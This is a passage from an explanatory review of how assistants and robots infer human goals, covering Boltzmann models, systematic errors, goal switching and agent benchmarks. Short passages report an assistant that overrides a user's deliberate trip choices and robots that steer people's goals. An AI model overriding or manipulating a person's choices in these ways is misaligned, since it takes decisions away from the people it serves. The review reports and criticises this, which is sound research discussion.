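The other experiment, a cooking game with 20 players, shows that the choice of optimisation objective matters. The layout optimised for clear goals gave better or similar predictions at most points, but worse ones about 30% of the way along a route. This happened because the optimiser's scoring penalised late errors more heavily than early ones. That weighting is wrong for an assistant that needs to help early.

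A room that makes people's goals obvious to a robot also makes them obvious to anyone who can see the robot's data. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of people could help surveillance. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also covers the opposite aim, changing an environment so that an observer takes as long as possible to recognise a person's goal.

### People who make their goals clear

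The person in the kitchen could solve the problem herself by turning left as soon as she comes in. This doesn't make her route longer, since it takes five steps whichever way she starts. Often, though, the clear route is longer than the natural one. In an example from Tung and colleagues, a person reaching for one of several cubes has to take a detour to make the target clear, because the direct path is ambiguous.

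The person reaching also has to know that the robot is watching and which goals it is considering. Reaching wide of a glass to show that she wants the mug doesn't help if the robot is deciding between the mug and a bowl. It may be reasonable to expect this knowledge of someone who is steering a robot or working beside one, but that doesn't improve the evidence in an inbox, which comes from people who weren't trying to show an assistant their goals.

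People can signal their goal to a robot more efficiently if they know what it has already inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), a screen showed participants the robot's current belief about their goal as a percentage, and they needed fewer inputs to guide it than without the display. One likely reason is that they could stop signalling once they saw that the robot had inferred their goal.

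A robot can also show which goal it has inferred by the way it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that when a physical robot did this, people found the collaboration better and spent less effort on control, but the tasks took longer. The researchers used only two targets, close together, and did not test what happens when the robot is confidently wrong. They suggest that clear, forceful movement toward the wrong target could be harder for a user to ignore.

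### Robots that make the next input more informative

People with severe motor impairments often control a robot arm with headrest switches or by sipping and puffing through a tube. These devices move the arm in only one or two directions at a time, so the person has to change *control mode* to use the others. Some modes reveal more than others about the person's goal. If two cups stand side by side, moving the arm sideways helps show which one the person wants, but raising it does not.

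*Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (Gopinath and Argall, 2017) calls its approach *inverse legibility* because the robot elicits clear signals from the person instead of making its own movements clear. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) reports a test of the approach with eight people and a real robot arm. When a participant pressed a button, the robot simulated movement in each direction, calculated how the probability of each goal would change, and switched to the control mode that would make the goals easiest to tell apart.

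When participants could ask the robot to choose a mode, they needed significantly fewer button presses with the headrest switches, but with a joystick the extra presses to request a mode cancelled out the reduction. They finished no faster with either device. They completed 92.5% of trials with the robot's help, against 97.9% when they changed modes only by hand. Participants strongly preferred the new system, but only half found it user-friendly. Each request took two seconds or more to compute, and some participants asked for a mode and then switched out of it without using it, perhaps because they did not understand why the robot had chosen it.

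In *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (2022), Gopinath, Thompson and Argall let the robot change its own position as well as the mode. They score each position by the *mutual information* between the goal and the user's next input, or how much that input should reduce uncertainty about the goal. Suppose two cups are equally likely. If the user would push forward for either, her next input carries no information about which one she wants. If the robot first moves to a point between the cups, she will push left for one and right for the other. If she never slips, that input carries one bit, which is enough to identify the cup. If she pushes the wrong way 10% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits. The researchers measured each user's slips in advance so the robot could allow for them.

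Nine people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot toward one of three or four goals, taking turns with it. On its turn, if the robot was uncertain of the goal, it moved to a position where the person's next input would reveal more about it. Otherwise, it moved toward the likeliest goal, as it always did in the comparison condition. When the robot sought information, people needed fewer mode changes and turns, and they finished sooner. However, these gains depend on the robot's list of possible goals including the true one. If it is missing, a more informative input may make the robot confident in the wrong goal sooner.

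Participants thought the information-seeking robot worked out their goal faster, but that the other robot was better at helping them move toward it. The reported difference in workload was not significant. A move that gathers information may bring the user no closer to her goal. She also has to give up control during the robot's turn, because she cannot interrupt it until it reaches its chosen position.

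## When people plan badly or make mistakes

People open the wrong drawer, fill the kettle without switching it on, or start a cake before checking for eggs. An assistant that infers goals from actions has to allow for such mistakes. The Boltzmann model does so with a single number, β.

The value of β strongly affects the result. When the helper saw someone take a fork from the drawer, it used a β of 1 and gave the table a posterior of 0.766. If it assumes that she is more error-prone and sets β to 0.2, the likelihoods become 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.599 for the table and 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.450 for the lunchbox, and the posterior for the table falls to 0.571. With a β of 3, the same action would give a posterior of 0.955. At a β of 0.2, the helper would need to see about four such actions to become as confident as it is after one at a β of 1. Setting β too high makes the helper overconfident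 on little evidence, while a β that is too low may leave it still undecided when the table is laid.

### Errors that repeat

Tuning β helps only with random, independent errors, whereas many human errors are systematic. Someone who doesn't plan far ahead, has a false belief about where things are, or always forgets the same step will make the same kind of mistake each time.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model given her destination still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

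Repeated errors mislead the observer more when the goal is unknown. Suppose she is either going straight to the office or stopping at a bakery on route A, and the observer gives the bakery a prior of 1%. Route A is 2 units worse than route B if she is going straight to the office, and 2 units better if she is stopping at the bakery. With β at 1, the posterior for the bakery is 7% after one morning on route A and 97% after four. If she has never noticed the shorter route, the observer has counted one mistake as four pieces of evidence. Lowering β to 0.2 only delays the error, since the posterior reaches the same 97% after 20 mornings.

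Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person chooses one policy that covers every situation and then sticks to it. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward), so good policies are still more likely than bad ones. But once the observer has seen her take route A, it assigns more probability to policies that include route A and expects her to take it again.

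They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing, even though it was given the aim of the game. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other human players. It needed no human data beforehand and adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes.

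Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners for a simulated human player. Partners trained with the new model outperformed those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, letting partners remember the human's earlier moves helped little, perhaps because it made them harder to train.

The test shows that the Boltzmann model can describe people very badly, but it doesn't show that the new model infers goals better, because the goal was known throughout. The new model could also make the opposite mistake. An observer that attributes route A to habit will be slow to infer that she really is going there for bread.

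### Telling what someone wants from how she errs

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observation can settle this kind of question. The paper describes a person using a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation and represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, with whatever biases she has. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

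Someone who burns her toast every morning may want it golden but set the dial too high, or she may like it burnt and set the dial correctly. The toast is the same either way, but an assistant should help with the toaster only in the first case.

The general argument applies to any planner p and reward function R that together produce the observed behaviour. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p combined with −R produces exactly the same behaviour. An observer therefore can't distinguish a person who competently pursues what she wants from one who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity between tea and coffee, which her next action may resolve.

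Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help much here because the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and adding two minus signs takes very little code. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler still, such as that she wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way, or that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. Either takes little more code than a description of her behaviour.

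A program that realistically describes a person's mistakes is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An assistant that assumes nothing about how people plan could do very badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

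The NeurIPS 2018 conference, which accepted the paper, published the reviews of the draft. One reviewer objected that an earlier paper had already proved the result about the shortfall. The reviewer also thought the argument about simplicity relied on a strong, unjustified assumption that the realistic account is complex even once the behaviour is known, but found the authors' later explanation of it convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no human data and that existing methods often perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The final version presents the complexity of the realistic account as a conjecture, supported mostly by informal arguments.

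An assistant has to decide what to do about the toast, and two accounts that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite kinds of help. One could object that physicists could add pairs of cancelling minus signs to their theories too, and this doesn't stop them from doing physics. But physicists can do without knowing which version is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two physical theories that no data can distinguish because they always make the same predictions. This doesn't matter in practice, since physicists can use either one to make predictions.

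The argument shows that an assistant needs assumptions about people that it can't learn from their behaviour alone, but not that good assumptions are hard to find. People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. A designer who tells a robot that hardly anyone likes burnt toast is supplying one such assumption. Asking the person also helps, but only if the assistant assumes that her answers reflect what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

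### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), on the plausible assumption that people plan sensibly but not very far ahead. Their simulated person can examine only a limited number of possible future states, and the limit varies at random. She searches in directions that look promising, with some randomness, until she reaches the goal or the limit. She then carries out the partial plan she has found, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

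SIPS infers a goal by keeping many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When a new action arrives, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action. It drops hypotheses with little weight and can bring back a discarded goal that has begun to look likely. The posterior for a goal is the share of the total weight on hypotheses with that goal.

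The test used a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open only one door. A short-sighted player may use a key on the first of two doors and then find that she can't open the second. Methods that assume the goal is always achievable can't explain this, because no plan from that point reaches the gem. SIPS can, because it allows for the possibility that the player didn't look far enough ahead to see the problem.

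In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of which included a detour or a failure, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. On one path, the player turned back to fetch a second key, but the Boltzmann model still favoured the wrong gem. It treats turning back as a fairly likely random slip, so its estimate of the player's goal changed too little.

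The researchers measured accuracy separately in four domains. The ordinary Boltzmann calculation was often too slow to finish properly, so they added a version that knew in advance which states the player would visit. No live assistant could have this information, but the comparison shows how much of the difference between methods is due to the model of the person rather than to computing time. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter of the actions and after three quarters.

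| Domain | SIPS, one quarter | Boltzmann with advance information, one quarter | SIPS, three quarters | Boltzmann with advance information, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi route | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Maze with gems | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

In three of the four domains, SIPS was better early on, when help is most valuable, but the Boltzmann model was better later in all four. However, the Boltzmann model's probabilities were much too cautious. Three quarters of the way through the spelling problems, it ranked the right word first 96% of the time but gave that word an average probability of only 45%, compared with 90% for SIPS. An assistant that used the Boltzmann model and waited to be 70% sure would therefore often hold back even when its best guess was correct. A higher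 β might have reduced this problem.

The comparison favours SIPS in one respect, because the imperfect paths came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes. But SIPS also did well on paths from five real people, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

### Mistaken goals and slips of the hand

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) extended SIPS to cover two kinds of mistake besides short-sighted planning. A person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, as when she spells "paer" instead of "pear". She may also carry out an action she did not plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

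The extended model's inferences correlated with the judgements of 18 people in the maze (0.87) and 27 in the spelling task (0.86). When a player in the maze used a key that she would need later, people recognised which gem she wanted as soon as the first door opened. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted toward a different gem, the only one she could still reach without a key. When a player spelled "paer", people inferred that she meant "pear", but the Boltzmann model assigned a higher probability to "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from there.

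The extended model matched people best overall, but not for every kind of mistake. For slips of the hand in the maze, models that allowed only for random errors did slightly better. In the spelling task, the Boltzmann model also matched people well when the player planned badly, probably because she needed only one or two moves to fix her mistake. This simpler model may therefore be good enough for small errors that people quickly correct.

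Choosing β remains difficult even then. The value that best matched people's judgements was 0.125 in the maze and 2 in the spelling task, a sixteenfold difference. An assistant with β tuned on one household task could be badly wrong about another.

The researchers also asked participants whether the player had made a mistake. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the spelling task, but participants in the spelling task correctly identified slips of the hand only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal without working out what went wrong, but an assistant needs to know both to fix the mistake.

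### What a wrong model costs

These models are all simplifications, so it matters how much harm an inaccurate one does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows for certain what real people want, so inferences about them are hard to check.

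A biased person can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. This was true of seven of the eight biases tested, at some strength. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and always picks the better option will choose tea every day, whether her preference is slight or strong. If she sometimes picks coffee, and does so more often when her preference is slight, then how often she picks it shows how strong her preference is.

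A driving simulation gave a similar result. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preferences. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, except that drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The observer had to choose among four possible sets of preferences. It typically gave the right set a probability of about 25% after watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, no better than a guess, and about 50% after watching those who planned three.

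The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, making only random errors, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person eats a biscuit from the counter without thinking of the cake in the fridge. An observer that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes biscuits about as much as cake, or more. A rough model of a person's mistakes can still help. Observers that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed random errors.

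The biscuit is also an option the person never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot thinks the flashy packet is equally likely to be worth 2 more to her than the plain one or 2 less. With β at 1, her purchase raises the robot's probability that she prefers the flashy packet from 0.5 to 0.881. But if she saw only that packet, she would have bought it whichever she preferred, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

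Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways in which a robot's list of a person's options could be wrong. The robot did worst when its list included the best option, which the person didn't have, and left out some options she did have. Its average loss was then 2.059, compared with 0.228 when the list included the best option and all of hers. When some of her options were missing, her choice could be the worst item on the list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted. This can't happen if the list includes all her options and she had more than one, because the list then also includes the worse options she rejected.

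The median loss was zero, so a few large losses account for much of the 2.059. Even so, the result supports the researchers' suggestion that a robot should err toward assuming that people have more options. This doesn't solve the peanut problem, because the robot's list in that case was already too long.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, an observer with a nearly correct model of how people choose actions can still be badly wrong about what someone wants. The proof applies when actions vary continuously. For any model and any set of observations, it constructs a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose wants the observer gets badly wrong. It does this by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the observer happened to see, so such a case is unlikely in practice.

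They also prove a more encouraging result, which holds under a condition on how behaviour depends on wants. Roughly, if making chocolate more attractive has led someone to choose it over vanilla, making it more attractive still must not send her back to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person and the model

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. c is larger when an action's probability falls more sharply as the person's wants move away from those that best explain the action. If c is 0.5 and the average difference is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2 for a quantity between 0 and 1. Halving the average difference halves the limit on the expected squared error.

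The researchers tested this with real behaviour by recording ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed skilled flying could mistake the crash site for the target. The observer's errors shrank steadily as the researchers made its model more like the real players, with no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a large error.

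This is good news for anyone trying to improve these models, but it is less reassuring about a particular assistant. The designer usually doesn't know how far the model is from the person, and the condition fails even in some simple navigation problems. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the limit when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing. They also cite an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, which concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

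### Correcting a choice or serving a mistake

Someone who leaves the sugar out of a cake may have forgotten it, or may be baking for a guest who can't eat it. If an assistant assumes the baker is competent, it may put the sugar away and make a real mistake harder to notice, but if it assumes she forgot, it may add sugar to a cake that was meant to have none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to account for the fact that people can fail to reach goals they really have, but they also caution that help with bad plans can reduce people's autonomy.

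Offering advice instead of acting leaves the decision with the person. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers users' wants and biases together and suggests actions they can reject. In a stock-management task, simulated users who overestimated or underestimated demand scored an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. The best method that learned what users wanted and then made the decisions itself scored 165.6. Advice did well partly because users could ignore bad suggestions. However, the simulated users behaved as the assistant's model assumed, and the researchers did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

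The other task was planning a day trip from 100 sights. About half of the simulated users refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, which the researchers defined as a bias. An assistant that could change the trip as well as give advice produced better trips than one that only gave advice, partly because it could add distant sights that these users would have rejected. The users could not interrupt it. A real person might stay within 500 metres because she has a bad knee. Her behaviour would look the same, but the assistant would be overriding a deliberate choice, and its estimate of how much she would enjoy the trip would still go up.

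## When people change or abandon their goals

Someone who puts the kettle on for tea and then decides to have orange juice has planned sensibly and made no mistake. Her earlier actions showed that she wanted tea, but she no longer does. An assistant that still gives those actions full weight will still fetch the teapot.

### Allowing for a switch

In the basic calculation, evidence never expires. Suppose a helper is 99% sure that a person is pursuing goal A and gives goal B the other 1%. She switches to B, and from then on each of her actions is four times as likely under B as under A. The odds in favour of A start at 99 to 1, and each action divides them by four:

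99 → 24.8 → 6.2 → 1.5 → 0.39

B becomes more likely than A only after the fourth action, which raises B's probability to 72%. The delay grows with the evidence for the old goal. If the helper had started with no preference and seen ten steps toward A, each favouring A by 4 to 1, it would need eleven equally strong steps toward B before B became more likely.

A model with goal switching assumes that she may have changed her mind before any action. If the chance of that is 10% each time, the helper first adjusts its probabilities:

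P(B) before the action = 0.9 × P(B) + 0.1 × P(A)

For the first action after the switch, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. The action favours B by 4 to 1, so the posterior for B is

4 × 0.108 / (4 × 0.108 + 0.892) = 0.326

For the next action, the same two steps give 0.361 and then 0.693. B now leads after two actions instead of four.

A model that expects changes of mind also infers some that never happened. Suppose she never switched, but opened the wrong cupboard and closed it again, and both actions happened to favour B by 4 to 1. The fixed-goal helper would give B only a 14% probability, while the switching helper would give it 69%. One clear step back toward A would return A to 68%, but by then a quick assistant might have put the teapot away.

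The switching model also loses confidence in a goal without any evidence of a change. After five actions that fit both goals equally well, its confidence in A falls from 99% to 66%. And if no action ever favours A by more than 4 to 1, its confidence can't rise above about 96%, so an assistant that acts only at 98% or above would never act. A lower assumed switching rate reduces these problems. At 1%, the helper needs three actions to detect a real switch, and the two-step detour raises the probability of B to only 27%. The right rate depends on how often people change their minds during a task, which probably varies a lot between tasks such as cooking supper and browsing for shoes.

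### Noise, a new goal or a finished errand

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman walking down a street who stops and runs back the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place as before, or she may have changed her mind. She may also have just posted a letter, unnoticed by the observer, and be hurrying to her next destination. Their models roughly match these explanations. One has a fixed goal and random errors, another has a goal that can change, and another has a subgoal on the way to the final goal.

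In the maze experiment, the changing-goal model fit people's judgments better than the fixed-goal one. In two more experiments, people judged the dot's goal in retrospect and predicted what it would do next, under conditions designed to tell the models apart. Baker and colleagues concluded that people are flexible about the kind of goal they attribute to others. An assistant that always used one of these models would therefore sometimes disagree with a human observer.

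The simple rule that considers only the dot's last move is an extreme case of the changing-goal model. With two goals and a 50% chance of switching, the adjustment above resets the probabilities to 50–50 before every action, so only the latest action affects the inferred goal.

The three explanations also call for different help. A cook might leave her cake mixture for two minutes to feed the cat. When she opens the tin of cat food, the fixed-goal model treats this as a slip, and the changing-goal model may infer that she has given up on the cake. An assistant that then clears away the flour has detected the change in her behaviour but misunderstood the reason for it.

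### When the next step never comes

Abandoning a goal can be harder to detect than switching to another, because it may produce no new actions. Someone who gives up on making tea may just leave the kitchen, and a program that updates its probabilities only when she acts will still assign a 99% probability to her making tea.

In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) described detecting abandoned goals as an open and significant problem for using plan recognition in real systems. Their solution uses a plan library. When an expected action never comes, the program treats this as evidence of abandonment and revises its probabilistic model of the person.

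When a person stops working toward a goal, that can be evidence that she has abandoned it. Suppose she is making breakfast and packing a lunch, and at any moment half of the steps open to her would advance the breakfast. If she chose among them at random, the probability that she would take six steps in a row for the lunch alone is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. At some point it becomes more plausible that she has given up on breakfast. This is an absolute test of fit, like Zurek and colleagues' check for missing goals.

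An assistant can't easily tell from inaction whether someone has abandoned a goal, because it has to know when to expect the next step. People often finish one job before starting another, so six steps in a row towards making lunch may not mean that someone has abandoned another task. Someone baking bread may do nothing for an hour while the dough rises. The person may also have taken the missing step where the assistant couldn't see it. The assistant therefore needs to know how long steps usually take and which ones it is likely to miss, and a list of plans doesn't include this information.

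### What survives a change

Once an assistant notices a change, it has to decide which of the earlier actions still matter. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot helping a mason lay bricks when a rainstorm drives the crew indoors to put up drywall. The water and buckets it has already brought are still useful for rinsing tools, but mixing more mortar is now counterproductive. The site is too noisy for the mason to explain this, so the robot has to infer it when the mason reaches for drywall screws.

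One robot helps a cook without knowing which recipe she is following. It stores many possible action sequences for each recipe and tracks sets of her actions. As long as at least one set fits a stored sequence, it assumes she hasn't switched recipes. When none fits, it infers a switch and searches her earlier actions for those that could belong to the same recipe as her latest one. It discards specialised actions first, because actions that appear in many recipes are more likely to remain useful. It keeps up to three of the resulting sets, since any of them could be the right one. It then does the steps that many of the remaining recipes share and leaves the cook the steps that distinguish them.

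The researchers tested this on a simulated cook who switched once, without saying so, from one of 30 recipes to another, and they covered all 870 possible switches. They compared the robot's new method with two methods that assume a fixed goal and with a Bayesian filter that makes the same kind of calculation as the switching model above. When the cook switched, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner than the others and wasted the fewest steps, even if she made a mistake 10% of the time. When she kept to one recipe, the Bayesian filter settled on it about as early as the new method did.

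This is good evidence for the whole system but not for any one part of it. The new robot chose its actions to reveal the cook's goal, whereas the filter only processed observations, so the improvement may not have come from keeping track of old actions. The test with a physical robot was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch soon after yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the filter had difficulty until the last step. The kitchen's rules also made the problem easier because nobody could repeat an action or wait, so the cook could not stop.

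### Users who announce the change

A change of goal should be easy to recognize when the user tells the assistant about it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 315 customer-service tasks for banks, airlines and shops. A simulated customer worked through a list of goals, such as proving her identity, reviewing her transactions and disputing one of them, and often said explicitly that she was moving on.

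On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of these shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns. However, an agent counted as recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and did not transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it then pursued that goal. Claude acknowledged fewer shifts than GPT-4o but did the tasks better, scoring 69.9% against 59.5% on a measure that combines correct actions, communication and compliance with policy. These models are old, and a customer who moves on to the next item on her list has not necessarily abandoned the previous one.

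IntentFlux, a benchmark from September 2026, tests withdrawals and replacements directly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that a program can mostly grade, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. They turned each task into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The user states every change but never restates the final requirements. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

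Eight models tried the same 125 tasks with the whole request given at once, with few changes, and with many changes. The table shows how often they earned full marks.

| Model | Request given at once | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 23.2% |
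| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 23.2% |

The drop is even steeper when we exclude the 42 tasks on which Gemini never earned full marks. Those tasks involved summaries and descriptions with graded scores. Of the other 83, Gemini solved 79 when it had the whole request at once and 33 after many changes.

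Conversation length explains little of the drop in scores when users change their requests. In a control test, Qwen3.5-122B received the final request in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation of the same length with changes. On maths problems, however, the extra messages alone lowered scores as much as the changes did. The researchers attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early.

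IntentFlux measures how much worse agents perform when they have to piece a request together, and obsolete requirements cause only part of that drop. Agents often correctly left out a withdrawn requirement and still failed. In the tool-use tasks, a common error was putting a new value in the wrong place.

On conversations of medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 without help. Two existing tools that shorten the conversation history made little difference (0.354 and 0.392), perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old requirement and its replacement. StateForge, the researchers' own tool, keeps a list of the current requirements and shows it to the model before it answers. When the user withdraws a requirement, the tool deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. StateForge raised the score to 0.467. A perfect list raised it only to 0.549, far below the 0.778 the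 model scored when given the correct request without the old conversation.

StateForge may be more elaborate than necessary. In a separate comparison that gave each method the same amount of computation, it scored 0.428 and a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference that chance could easily explain. The user can also supply the recap. When Qwen worked with live tools, such as those for booking and delivery, its average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 if the user changed the request and didn't repeat the change, but it was 0.720 if the user restated the final request at the end.

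The users in these two benchmarks tell the agent what has changed, or at least usually signal it, but someone an assistant is silently watching does not. If agents lose track of changes that users state outright, there is little reason to expect them to do better with changes they have to infer.

### Users who don't announce it

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation with Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which the simulated user changes her goal without saying so. Her first request may already be incomplete or wrong. The agent can ask questions or propose a solution, but the user has limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up twice as much of it as a question.

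When an agent fails after the goal changes, the benchmark uses a program to check whether the agent's final answer would have been correct for the previous goal. *Staleness* is the share of these failures that pass this check. *Reaction time* is the number of turns between the last change and an accepted answer, counting only the tasks that succeed. The table gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on customer-service tasks for a shop. The last agent in the table keeps a ledger of requirements, checks its answers against the ledger and writes itself advice for later tasks.

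| Agent | Success, goals fixed | Success, goals may change | Success after a change | Staleness | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 73% | 50% | 33% | 66% | 3.0 turns |
| Asks freely | 87% | 68% | 56% | 72% | 4.9 turns |
| Asks, with ledger, checks and advice | 86% | 71% | 61% | 74% | 5.6 turns |

In most failures after a change, the agents therefore correctly answered the user's earlier request instead of the new one. This depends on the task. On a shopping website, staleness was only 8% to 10% for the same three agents, so most failures there had other causes.

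Staleness and reaction time are easy to misread because the agent that never asks scores best on both but succeeds least often. Its staleness is lower because it also fails in many other ways. As a share of all tasks with a change, stale answers make up roughly 44% for this agent and 29% for the one with the ledger. Its reactions are faster because it uses no turns on questions, and the measure leaves out tasks where it never caught up.

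Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from asking questions at all. For GPT-5.5, the method mattered almost as much. Its success rate after a change was 27% without questions, 55% with them, and 74% with the ledger, checks and advice. On airline tasks, however, the more elaborate agent did no better after a change than one that only asked questions, at least with DeepSeek.

The researchers also looked for such problems in 16,596 conversations with a commercial agent. Among the conversations on which two language-model judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what she had asked for. That figure includes ordinary miscommunication, so it doesn't estimate how often people change their minds. The judges also found examples of every kind of change that the benchmark covers.

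Even these users give an agent more information than the woman in the kitchen does, because they answer most questions and reject wrong proposals. If the assistant only watches her, its only evidence is her next action or the lack of one.

### When the assistant changes the goal

An assistant's help can itself change a person's goal by making some goals easier to reach than others. Suppose someone's preference for tea over coffee is worth one step of effort to her. In the Boltzmann model with β at 1, she makes coffee 27% of the time. A robot wrongly guesses that she wants coffee, so it grinds the beans and fills the pot, which saves her three steps. Coffee is now the better option by two steps, and she chooses it 88% of the time.

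The robot may take her acceptance as proof that it guessed correctly, but someone with a mild preference for tea would usually have accepted the coffee too. She isn't necessarily worse off, since tea was worth only one extra step to her and taking the coffee saved her three. The harm comes later, if the robot mistakes her choice for a habit and makes coffee every morning. To avoid this, it has to account for the steps its help saved her when it interprets what she does.

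Some researchers want robots to influence people's goals deliberately. Ghose and colleagues describe earlier systems that guide people toward safer or more precise goals, and object that these systems assume people are unsure what they want and open to influence. Their own robot also steers a simulated cook, but only toward actions that reveal her recipe. The cook switched recipes at random, whatever the robot did, so the experiment could not show whether this steering changes what people decide to make.

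A question can lead a user to change her goal, just as an action can. Asking a shopper whether she wants the black jeans may make her think of grey. In Drift-Bench++, a question that touches on something the user could change has a 20% chance of making the default user reconsider and an 80% chance for a more suggestible one. The user answers first and changes her mind afterwards, so even an answer the agent has just received can be out of date.

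After a goal change, the agent with the ledger succeeded in 61% of shop tasks with the default user but only 34% with the suggestible one. Suggestibility may not be the reason, because the two users also differ in patience and in when their goals change. The benchmark also caps the number of changes, so each change that a question provokes replaces one that could have happened later. The cap is fair to agents that ask a lot, but it prevents the benchmark from measuring whether their questions make people change their minds more often.

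## Deciding whether to wait, ask or act

After watching someone take a fork from the drawer, the helper was 76.6% sure that she was setting the table. Whether it should fetch the plates also depends on how much effort that would save her if the guess is right and how much trouble it would cause if wrong.

### The threshold for acting

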